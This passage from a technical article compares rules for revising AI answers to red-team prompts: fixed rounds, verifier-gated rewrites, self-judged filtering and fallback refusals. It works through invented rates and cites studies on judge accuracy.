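With the same invented rates and a good check ($d = 0.9$, $e = 0.05$), the gain is $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.0135$, slightly less than before because the check misses a tenth of the harmful answers. The loss drops from 0.019 to $0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.02$, or about 0.001. The round now lowers the harmful share from 5% to about 3.7%, and the threshold falls from 6.25% to about 0.4%. The model has to rewrite only about 93 of every 1,000 answers.

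Using a poor check to choose which answers to revise can be worse than revising them all. Qi and colleagues tested how well Gemma 3 4B judged puzzle answers, using 50 right ones and 50 wrong ones. The model correctly rejected 29 of the wrong answers, but it also rejected 24 of the right ones. If that check had decided which of the 100 answers to revise, and its errors were unrelated to how the revisions turned out, the expected improvement would have been about 10 points, compared with the 15 that the model gained by revising everything. When many answers are wrong, a check that misses so many of them prevents more corrections than new mistakes.

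The wording of a check can matter as much as the model that carries it out. Qi and colleagues tried four verification prompts on the same 60 puzzle questions. The accuracy of Gemma 3 27B ranged from 68% to 90%, and a general-purpose prompt did better than the one written for these puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter version scored between 53% and 60% with the same prompts, so better wording couldn't make up for a model too weak to judge. But on maths problems, even the small model reached 81% to 89%. A check therefore needs testing on the kind of answer it will judge, which for this method means harmful and harmless answers to red-team prompts.

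### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the same invented rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful. It assumes that each rewrite takes two calls and that the check's mistakes on a revision are independent of its mistakes on the draft.

| Rule | Harmful answers left | Rewriting calls | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One more round for every answer | 54 | 2,000 | 0 |
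| Rewrite every answer, keep a revision only if it passes the check | 38 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite only the flagged answers | 37 | 185 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite only the flagged answers, then use a fixed refusal if the revision fails the check | 8 | 185 | 1,093 |

A small, fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule and the only one that doesn't need a judge while the pipeline runs. It suits a developer who has measured $f$ and $s$ once and knows roughly where the gains end. But because the rule treats every answer alike, the pipeline leaves answers that need more revision harmful if the limit is one round, and edits thousands of answers that were already sound if the limit is four.

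The jailbreak study and PolicyMem stopped revising once an answer was judged safe, which adapts the number of rounds to each case. This rule leaves sound answers unchanged, so the second and fourth rounds of the theft conversation would not have happened. The outcome then depends on the judge. Pan and colleagues' results favour a judge that hasn't seen the exchange, and Xu and colleagues' results favour a model other than the author. The rule also needs an upper limit on rounds, since the judge's misses accumulate.

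Accepting only improvements means checking after each rewrite instead of before it. In the invented example, this leaves almost the same number of harmful answers but takes about eleven times as many rewriting calls as checking first. Its advantage is that a judge can compare the two versions directly and detect that the new one has lost something, but only if it checks for losses. A judge that checked only whether each version was harmless would pass the fourth theft revision along with the third.

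The evidence on letting a model judge its own improvements is mixed. Xu and colleagues' models applied such a rule and still overrated themselves. Qi and colleagues had better results when they used self-judgment to filter training data. They kept a pair of answers only when the model rejected its draft and accepted its revision, then trained the model to prefer the revision. Gemma 3 12B's score on the puzzles rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached when the true solutions replaced its own judgments. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% to 42.2%, against 46.6% with the true solutions, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Self-judged filtering may therefore be good enough for a capable model on a task it can check, but a helpful-only model that fails to recognise harm can't reliably check whether its revisions are harmless.

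A fixed refusal after the last attempt makes the largest difference in the table, because the hypothetical reviser fixes only 30% of the harmful answers and the refusal replaces most of the rest. About 32 of the 1,000 answers become refusals, about three of which replace sound answers. PolicyMem handles its last failures this way, and it is usually a good trade for a system that answers users directly.

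Stock refusals are less suitable for training data, because a model trained on many copies of one refusal may learn to give the canned, unexplained replies that Bai and colleagues set out to remove. Deleting those examples avoids this problem and leaves the same eight harmful answers, but it also removes the hardest prompts, which are probably the most useful for training the next model. A developer could instead have a stronger model or a person answer those prompts. That would mean only about 32 answers per 1,000 prompts, but nearly 6,000 for all 182,831 of the original red-team prompts.

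The studies of self-bias, score inflation, contextual drag and flipped answers didn't compare these rules on harmful requests, so the ranking in the table depends on invented rates and can change with them. If the reviser fixed 90% of the remaining harmful answers instead of 30%, one more round for every answer would leave 24 harmful answers, rewriting only the flagged ones would leave 10, and adding the refusal would leave about six.
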